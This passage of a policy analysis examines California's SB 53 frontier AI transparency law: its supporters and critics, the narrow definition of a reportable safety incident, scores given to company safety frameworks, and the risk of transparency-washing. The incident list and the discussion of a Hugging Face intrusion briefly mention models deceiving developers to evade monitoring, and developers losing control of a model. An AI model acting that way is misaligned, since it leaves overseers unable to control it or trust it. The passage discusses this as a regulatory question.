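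Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed both bills. In 2024 its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, compared SB 1047 to *Blade Runner* and urged lawmakers to focus on "real-life bad actors and harms" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). The committee listed it among SB 53's opponents but did not give the group's reasons.

The committee accepted many of the facts behind the old objection. It wrote that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and workforce displacement were already having real-world effects, and it described large-scale malicious use and loss of control as "more speculative". It then cited the evidence dilemma and presented SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. This is a better answer than denying that the evidence is thin, because legislators can support a disclosure rule without believing that a catastrophe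 is likely.

This argument for disclosure doesn't justify limiting it to catastrophic risks. If the aim is to learn what AI does to people, a state could also ask the same companies to publish tests for discrimination or report suicides linked to chatbots. California has dealt with some of these harms in separate laws, but its attempts at a general rule on automated decisions have failed.

Many groups concerned with present harms backed SB 53 anyway. The committee's list of supporters includes TechEquity Action, Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions, as well as Anthropic. The bill also gave such groups a small role in planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Three of the planning consortium's 14 members were to represent labour organizations, and three were to be people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 1047's early draft had reserved no seats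 for workers on its proposed board.

### What the public can learn from SB 53

The most sensitive information that SB 53 produces goes to the state and not to the public. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of risks from internal use are all exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymized summary of incidents only from 1 January 2027. Until then, neither side can use the number of incident reports as evidence. A low number would prove little anyway, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. There are four kinds:

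1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

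Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases that cause actual harm. As a result, if thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody was hurt.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test of the definition. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. It would apply only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company and their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way. A law meant to inform the state about emerging dangers should make clear whether it covers such an incident.

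The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The public can read the companies' frameworks and the reports they publish when they release a model. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a system card, which is where Anthropic described what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards. Evidence of rising capabilities in these documents helps supporters of SB 1047 more than its critics. But leading companies published such documents before SB 53 existed, so it is hard to know how much the law has added. The risk assessments that it requires companies to summarize cover only catastrophic risks, so they can't show how common or serious present harms are.

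### Recording risk without reducing it

A law can require disclosure without reducing the danger. The legislature came close to admitting this in SB 53's findings, where it wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty.

How much SB 53 reduces risk depends largely on what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Every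 company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

The scores rate companies' written commitments, not what they do, and some of the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But it also calculates that a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores.

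Vague promises are a particular problem for SB 53, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A promise to take appropriate steps is much harder to break than a promise to stop training at a measurable level of danger. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, although it also requires them to publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and the requirement should at least make such changes easier to notice.

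The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported evidence-seeking policy in its comments on the draft of the California Report, but it warned of "transparency-washing", meaning token disclosures that place no burden on developers and hold nobody to account. CDT argued that such disclosures could do harm by using up the political will for better rules. This resembles the distraction hypothesis, except that here a weak rule takes attention from a stronger one on the same danger. CDT thought it was of little use to publish only that a model's risk was "low" or "medium", and asked for enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, whereas SB 53 requires summaries.

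Disclosure can still reduce risk indirectly. CDT expected developers to be more reluctant to skip a test if they had to admit it publicly. Anthropic, supporting SB 53, told the committee that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Both effects are plausible, but neither organization measured them.

Disclosure is also valuable if it leads to better decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disclosure costs developers $5 million a year and has a one-in-ten chance each year of leading legislators to a decision worth $100 million more than the one they would otherwise have made. The disclosures are then worth an average of $10 million a year, twice their cost. The better decision might be to adopt a strict rule, or to drop one that the evidence no longer supports. Disclosure is not worth the $5 million if the reports are too vague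 to change anyone's mind or nobody in government has the expertise to understand them.
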